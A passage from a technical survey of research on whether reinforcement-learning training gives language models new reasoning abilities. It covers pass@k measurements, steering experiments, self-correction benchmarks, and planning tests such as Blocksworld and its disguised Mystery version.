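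Lowering a model's "temperature", the usual way to make it less random, sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, and the result can be quite different. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening leads to one complete answer, with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to three, with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings, as a low temperature does, favours the second, because 0.6² = 0.36 is greater than 0.4² = 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers favours the first, because 0.4² = 0.16 is greater than 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Power sampling can therefore avoid a probable opening that leads only to improbable continuations.

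Computing this for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and keeps or discards the rewrite by a rule that favours the more probable version. After ten rounds, the model writes the next block. The program never checks whether an answer is correct. These are the single-answer scores, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

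| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling produced 87% of the improvement in mathematics that GRPO training did, and lowering the temperature alone produced two thirds. Power sampling did better than training on programming, which the GRPO run had not covered. It generates about nine times as many tokens, but it did not reduce pass@k.

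However, the GRPO model in this comparison had changed much less than R1-Zero. Its answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with the base model's 600, while R1-Zero's grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The experiment shows that better sampling can replace a modest amount of training on short answers, but not that it could make V3-Base match R1-Zero.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened in the base model's internal activity instead. They worked in three steps:

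1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step, according to the model's internal activity as it wrote them.
2. For each type they computed a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the base model more likely to produce that kind of step when added to its internal activity.
3. They let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

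For four pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning alone, steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests. Steering raised the largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, from 69.5% to 95.5% on school word problems, while its trained version scored 97.2%. Random vectors made the base model worse, so the gains depended on the particular directions used. For distilled models, steering closed only 11% of the gap on average, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds something the base model lacks.

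On harder problems, steering did less well than the 76% average. For the two larger pairs, it closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on competition mathematics. The base model also had a lot of help from the reasoning model, which determined when to intervene and whose output Venhoff and colleagues had used to fit the vectors. The experiment supports the view that base models can carry out many individual reasoning steps. But the reasoning model determined which step to take next, and that is a large part of solving a problem.

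### Do lucky answers inflate pass@k?

Mathematics tests usually check only the final answer, and with enough attempts a model can reach it by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models do not guess uniformly, but faulty reasoning can still end in the right number.

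In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. An attempt counts only if both its final answer and its written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters checked each solution several times.

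Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which are too recent to have been in the base model's training data. On two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, the difference was small because the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

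Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning before it. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the correct answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. When α is greater than β, sound reasoning earns an above-average reward, and GRPO makes it more common. If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and half the attempts are sound, the average reward is 0.6, so sound attempts earn on average 0.3 more than that and faulty ones 0.3 less. The argument assumes that the model already produces some sound attempts, so it explains how they become more frequent but not how a model would find a completely new method.

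Lucky answers cannot account for all of Yue and colleagues' results. They removed AIME 2024 problems that were easy to guess, then read the base model's solutions to the ones it rarely solved. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. Of the 25 hardest school word problems, 24 did. The base models also caught up in programming, where luck is even less likely to explain the results because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by chance.

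The CoT-Pass@K result depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and reported results under both strict and lenient rules for combining repeated checks, but a judge trained on long reasoning may still mark a terse but valid base-model solution as incomplete. The best evidence for their view comes from AIME 2025, whose problems were both hard and new. Training seems to have increased the number of these problems for which the model could produce a sound solution, at least within 1,024 attempts.

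### When small improvements multiply

A model can also gain the ability to do a long task without learning any new step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem that needs five correct steps in a row. If a base model gets each step right 30% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 70% increases that probability to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

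Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented systems of symbols, so that no model could have memorised the answers. In one, modelled on the Enigma cipher machine, each state has three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, using GRPO for 100 steps, and tested them on chains of two to five operations.

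Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight after training, and the average success rate within that group was 60%. The models had never practised a chain. The starting rate may not have been exactly zero, but it was at most a few per cent, so the rise to 60% is large. Training also made some of the Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had previously done well.

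Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% will fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, so the problem will usually look impossible, but with 1,024 attempts it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Wang and colleagues would then call the trained model's success a new ability, while Yue and colleagues would call it an old one. For chains of ten steps, the difference is more than a matter of definition. At 70% per step, a model would need about 35 attempts on average. At 30% per step, the base model would need about 170,000, too many for anyone to sensibly describe it as able to do the task.

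A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, however small, as Wu and colleagues point out. In the strictest sense, then, training never enables it to write a text that it couldn't write before. It is more useful to ask whether training makes a practically unreachable solution reachable, which is most likely on chained tasks.

### Problems the base model never solves

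In GRPO, a model learns nothing about correctness from a question if every attempt fails. If it solves a problem 0.24% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer only about 4% of the time. The model can therefore learn a rare solution if it is trained on the problem often enough, but the hardest problems contribute least to training.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a small number of worked examples in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. They then selected 20 problems near the limit of its ability, half just within it and half just beyond it, and trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to them. After that they applied ordinary GRPO, and they repeated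 the whole cycle three times. On three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning without the examples lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen examples thus enabled the training to raise pass@256, but because they came from a stronger model, the result does not show that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

Another option is to train for longer. ProRL, an NVIDIA project, used several techniques to keep a model trying varied answers during a long run, including periodically resetting the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. Its developers reported in 2025 that prolonged training expanded the range of problems a small model could solve. Four of them later joined Wu and colleagues in a more detailed test of the claim.

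That test produced evidence for both sides. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting model also solved every puzzle. On three other kinds of task, including a harder version of graph colouring, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

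Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real. But the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the questions, which left only 841 to gain. ProRL gained about 6% of the 841 and lost about 7% of the 2,563. Losses outnumber gains largely because ProRL had many more questions to lose than to gain, although the 841 were presumably also the hardest. The starting model was a distilled version of R1, so the experiment measures what long reinforcement learning adds to a model that had already learned to reason by imitation.

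*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest in scale to frontier models. Tang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". If they are right, some of the disagreement comes from measuring at different points in training, because a researcher who compares a version of the model from after pass@1024 levelled off with a later one will see only sharpening.

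The early rise in Ring-Zero may not come entirely from new reasoning. Its base model rarely wrote out its steps, and starting to do so could have let it solve many more problems. Tang and colleagues describe the discovery phase as unlocking dormant routes to a solution. Smaller models have not shown the two phases consistently. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, it briefly solved more questions than at the start but ended with fewer. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

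### From small open models to frontier training

Most of these experiments differ greatly from the training of a leading model. The run in the table of training steps above produced about 460,000 answers of up to 8,192 tokens each. R1-Zero's run produced more than eleven times as many, with a length limit at least four times as high. The smaller run also went through its 2,000 questions almost 29 times, while R1-Zero's run went through its own questions 1.6 times. Between steps 150 and 450, the smaller run's pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training questions but only 3.2 on new ones. At least part of the late fall in pass@256 may therefore come from training too long on too few questions, which a developer with more data can avoid.

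Frontier developers also do not rely on reinforcement learning alone. R1, for instance, learned from worked examples as well. Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both found that imitating such examples can add things the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger runs, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of feedback might take reinforcement learning past the base model's limits, but did not test any of these at scale.

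Larger base models could also make the opposite view more plausible, that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, steering did almost nothing for the smallest distilled models but closed roughly 15% to 20% of the gap for the larger ones, apparently because larger base models already contain more of the relevant behaviours. Frontier base models may already have many such abilities, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private, so outsiders cannot check by sampling a thousand attempts.

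There is good evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning on small models mostly make the models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and often make some rare solutions harder to find. The evidence that reasoning training can never add an ability is much weaker. Results from chained tasks, AIME 2025 and the early part of the Ring-Zero run suggest that training sometimes does add one, at least for any number of attempts that someone might actually make.

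### Why users notice a large change either way

Users normally get one answer to a question, so pass@1 is the score that matters to them. The Qwen model in the table of training steps solved about a third of MATH500 problems in one attempt before training and about three quarters afterwards. Before training, it could solve 96% of them within 256 attempts, but a user would have to read up to 256 solutions and recognise the correct one.

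Taking the most common of many answers removes some of that work, but only when the correct answer is the most frequent. In the example at the start of this section, this method would probably get question A right, because the base model is correct 30% of the time and its errors may be scattered over many answers. It would usually fail on question B, where the model is correct only 5% of the time and a single common mistake can easily be more frequent than the correct answer.

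Losing the ability to solve some questions matters more when a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program. The user can then sample the base model repeatedly and keep an answer that passes. The base model has a 95% chance of solving question B within 59 attempts, while the trained model will never solve it. Without such a check, a user who takes a single answer from the trained model has a 95% chance of getting question A right, up from 30% with the base model, but loses the 5% chance on B.

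## Finding and fixing their own mistakes

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, reject a step and try again. The models of 2023 rarely did this unprompted, and when researchers asked them to review their work, their changes often made the answers worse. Self-correction matters when a user takes only one answer from a model, because the user has no other answer to compare it with and relies on the model to catch mistakes.

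### Asking for a review in 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each model three prompts in a row, asking it to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using that review. The model had no tools and no hint about whether its first answer was right. The tests, scored as percentages, included GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

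| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the known answers to stop the model from revising once it was right. With that help, GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. The models could therefore fix some mistakes, but they could not tell which answers were wrong.

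For the strongest models, the evidence that reviewing their answers did not help is better than the evidence that it did harm. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions, so its first drop on GSM8K was eight questions. The size of the drop also depended on the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K with one prompt, but only half a point with "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation".

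A strong model also has more to lose from a review. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a) × R − a × H

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. At GPT-4's 95.5%, a review that spoils 1% of the right answers has to repair more than 21% of the wrong ones to break even. For a model that starts at 50%, repairing 1% is enough.

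Zhang ran such reviews on 29 open models. The reviews lowered accuracy for 10 of the 28 models tested on GSM8K, and for 20 of 28 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no reasoning training, corrected 35.0% and made 19.1% wrong. The two have different base models, so reasoning training may not be the only reason for the gap.

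### The same test in 2026

The result from 2023 no longer holds as a general rule. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and found that review now usually helps. The gains were largest on a logic task called SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without any right answer being changed to a wrong one, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

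Review helps much less when an answer is hard to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. On a set of difficult multiple-choice puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Huang and colleagues' explanation still seems right for such questions.

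Reasoning training is only one possible cause of the improvement since 2023. The newer models differ from GPT-4 in many ways, and Stav and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where reviewing an answer might help. They suggest that the Gemini Pro models gained little because these models may already correct themselves while reasoning, before giving a first answer.

### Planting a mistake in the model's own reply

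Corrections within a single response are hard to study because nobody knows in advance where a model will go wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) therefore plants the mistakes. In the simplest case, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted text is "The answer is 3." This text appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message has the knowledge to correct its own reply but fails to use it.

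Tsui tested 14 open models that answered without long reasoning. Ten were ordinary models and four were Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which they still reached the right answer.

| Position of the mistake | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
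| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as the percentage by which accuracy is lower after the model's own error than after the user's error. It averaged 64.5%, which is a relative gap and not the share of their own errors that the models missed. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training.

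Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. The matched pairs below show average accuracy over the three sets when the mistake was in the model's own reply.

| Pair | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, plus "Wait" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (updated versions) | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
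| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

The Qwen3 results are the most informative because the parameters had been through reasoning training whether thinking was on or off. With thinking off, the 32-billion-parameter model almost never recovered from mistakes. Reasoning training had taught it to correct itself while thinking, but this did not carry over to its direct answers.

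The experiment probably exaggerates how much "Wait" would help in ordinary use. Tsui always placed the word after a mistake, so the scores do not measure how often it would make a model abandon correct work. Planted mistakes are also easier to recognise than natural ones. Three small models corrected only about 4% to 11% of their own earlier mistakes when Tsui presented those mistakes as a user's. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four ordinary open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the location of the error was known.

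*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) found a similar result by moving the same false claim between the model's own thoughts and outside sources. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the claim 40% of the time when it was in the model's own thoughts and 90% of the time when it came from a user. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 76.7% of such claims in its own thoughts, and changing the source made no significant difference. Each condition had only 30 problems, and the scores count only explicit corrections, although models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim.

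Reasoning models make such silent corrections too. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of four models. On school word problems, Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7% of cases. The other three models, distilled from R1, did so in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% they gave the right final answer even though their reasoning had ended in a wrong one. They seldom did this when the mistakes were their own. The smallest distilled model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the word problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases.

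### How a final-answer reward favours repair

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in instruction tuning. People who write example answers normally remove their false starts, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in several public training sets. In the five ordinary sets, the median example contained none. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A model that imitates only clean solutions is given almost no training in recovering from a mistake.

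A reward based on the final answer is the same for an attempt with a corrected mistake as for one without mistakes. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question under GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Four contain no mistake, and the other twelve contain a mistake that the model corrects in two cases. The six correct answers each get an advantage of about +1.29, and the ten incorrect ones get about −0.77 each. Training therefore makes the words that led to the two corrections more likely, although no person demonstrated them.

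R1-Zero used "wait" more often as its training went on, which fits this account. Training also rewards avoiding mistakes in the first place, so better scores after reasoning training do not by themselves show better self-correction.

Models can also learn to correct themselves by imitating examples. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning, more than 98% of them on subjects other than mathematics. On school word problems, the model's accuracy after a mistake was planted in its own answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy when the mistake came from the user fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so the training probably made the model more likely to recheck what it had just written, rather than better at mathematics.

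### A backtracking signal in the base model

Some of the internal mechanisms that let a model change course exist before reasoning training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from R1. They ran the same reasoning texts through both models and recorded each model's internal activity, typically 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked to try another approach. They then subtracted the model's average activity to get a "direction" for each model, which is the kind of steering vector Venhoff and colleagues used.

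The base model's direction and the distilled model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often, about as effectively as adding the distilled model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction also did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that comes before the decision to backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the training put an existing representation to a new use.

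Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments do not contradict this, because they fitted their vectors to make base models write particular kinds of step. Ward and colleagues' evidence is limited to one small model, which had learned by imitating R1 rather than through its own reinforcement learning. The direction was also active in many passages without backtracking, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

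If something like doubt prompts a reasoning model to correct itself, the model should sometimes turn back before an error becomes obvious. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined responses in which a model left a wrong path and reached the right answer. Qwen3-8B did this 576 times after an explicit problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and 179 times after doubt alone. The ordinary models made few corrections of the second kind.

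### Checks that change the answer and checks that repeat it

Most of the checking in a reasoning model's output does not change whether the answer is right. *First Try Matters* examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. It located every possible final answer in each response and treated everything after the first as re-checking. More than 90% of re-checks kept the same answer or replaced one correct version with another, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Re-checking used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

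These figures make re-checking look less useful than it is, since a check cannot correct an answer that is already right. When the researchers automatically stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it scored 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing removed about a fifth of its errors, and the extra text made up about 30% of the tokens. Much of the re-checking happens on easy questions, where there is little to fix. The study also does not count mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches a first answer.

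Reinforcement learning added little to this late checking. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from reasoning examples, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from re-checking by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The reward is the same whether a model avoids a mistake or repairs it, and training mostly helped these two models avoid mistakes.

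A check can also be correct and still not affect the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. They call a step "decorative" if the average is at most half a percentage point. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the check contained the right ones, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

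More thorough checking can work better, at least when an answer is likely to be wrong. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting reasoning models to reflect more fully fixed 69.3% of cases in which their self-correction had failed. The result depends heavily on the model and the prompt, since *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that forced reflection fixed fewer than 5% of wrong responses for most of the models it tested. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked models to reconsider when they were uncertain, as measured by how widely they spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. This raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 8.4 points, whereas the models' own changes of strategy did not reliably help even when uncertainty was high.

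## Puzzles that need many correct steps

A model that seldom makes a mistake can still fail on a long problem. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it doesn't correct them, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ, as in Wang and colleagues' five-step example. A model that is 98% accurate per step completes 50 steps without an error 36% of the time, while one that is 99.9% accurate does so 95% of the time, even though the two would score almost the same on one-step questions.

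Repair changes the sum. If the model finds and fixes a share c of its errors, and never spoils a correct step while checking, its chance of finishing becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of solving a puzzle that needs 50 correct steps. Correcting half its errors raises that chance to 61%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 90%. The 2023 models rarely corrected their errors unprompted. Reasoning training can raise both the accuracy of each step and the share of errors a model corrects.

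A system outside the model can also correct its errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one is k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the vote picks the right answer with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). At p = 98% and k = 3, the error rate per step falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 118,000. Using fairly small models without reasoning training, the system made more than a million moves without error in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The researchers had already defined the steps, so the result doesn't show whether the system could work out a long procedure itself.

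### Blocksworld and its disguised version

Blocksworld is a standard test in automated planning in which a single hand rearranges blocks into stacks. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top. Each action changes which actions are possible next, so the solver has to keep track of the whole arrangement. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes earlier models' failures to the need to track the arrangement and to recover after a move that blocks a later one.

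Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, describe a puzzle with four blocks. The blue block is on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. They also use a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names, so the solutions match step for step. "On top of" becomes "craves", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and the goal becomes "object c craves object b".

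| Step | Plain version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules, but it greatly affects a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks. The test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. These are the percentages of problems that each model solved without seeing a worked example.

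| Model | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 |

Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits, in case the disguise had leaked into o1-preview's training data. The model still solved 37.3% of the problems, while earlier models had solved none. A longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap in Logistics, a set of problems about delivering packages. The model solved 94% of these in plain form and 52% with random names.

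GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the disguised problems when the prompt explained what every disguised term meant in ordinary Blocksworld, so its trouble went beyond vocabulary. It could do some planning in plain terms, and language models are generally good at translation, but it mostly failed to combine the two. o1-preview's answer to the disguised example shows one way of coping. After each action, it lists the facts the action required, those it made true and those it made false. The next step can then start from a written record of the current state.

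OpenAI kept secret which model o1-preview was built from, so it is unclear how much of this comes from reasoning training. Valmeekam and colleagues guess that the base model was a modified GPT-4o. If so, the rise from 35.5% to 97.8% is close to a before-and-after comparison of reasoning training.

The gains shrank on longer problems. On 110 plain instances with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. This drop is larger than a constant error rate per step would produce. Even if every small problem had needed only two steps and every large one forty, a model that solved 97.8% of the small problems would have solved 64% of the large ones at a constant error rate. Tracking more blocks presumably made each step harder. The early version of o1-preview also seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered the score.

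Using o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 small problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### Planning in late 2025 and 2026

Newer models soon needed a harder test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced all the names. The last row of the table shows a conventional planner that won one of the competition's tracks.

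| System | All domains, plain (of 360) | All domains, disguised (of 360) | Blocksworld, plain (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1, released in 2025 without reasoning training, did far worse than R1, released the same year. The two models differ in other ways, but Corrêa and colleagues also think reasoning training is the likely cause of the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

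Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729. A model would have to get 99.96% of the steps right to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long without repairs. But many of these plans repeat a simple pattern. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes more moves than necessary but hardly any search.

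The disguise also worked less well than intended. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the hidden domain from its structure, for example by recognising a puzzle about pushing boxes. It did this in four domains, including Blocksworld, and memory of similar problems may have helped it there. In the four domains it never identified, the disguise lowered its total by only seven problems, so memory explains little of its score on those.

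Some recent results are weaker. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models on the older Mystery Blocksworld in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%, less than o1-preview did in 2024. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it ran without reasoning, which was off by default in GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the series. A language model graded the answers, which adds some noise but not enough to explain a 64-point gap.

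Familiar names still help some models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced more and more of the terms that describe a Blocksworld state, without otherwise changing the problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, and its additional failures were malformed plans or illegal moves.

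### Problems with no solution

A good planner should also detect when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld goals impossible by adding a condition, such as requiring block c to be on block d while d is on c. Earlier models almost never identified these problems as impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27%, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and gave a full but unworkable plan for the other 54%. In one answer, it treated a condition as met because it had been true earlier in the plan. When the problems used random names, o1-preview identified only 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

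Better prompts have not fixed this in models without reasoning training. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tried six prompting strategies and three kinds of agent with four models of the GPT-4o generation. The systems recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks.

Reasoning models from late 2025 did much better on two other puzzles. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, and on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. Some puzzles of each kind had no solution. These are the percentages each model got right.

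| Model | 8-puzzle, solvable | 8-puzzle, unsolvable | Logic puzzle, solvable | Logic puzzle, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 28.9 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.6 | 97.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
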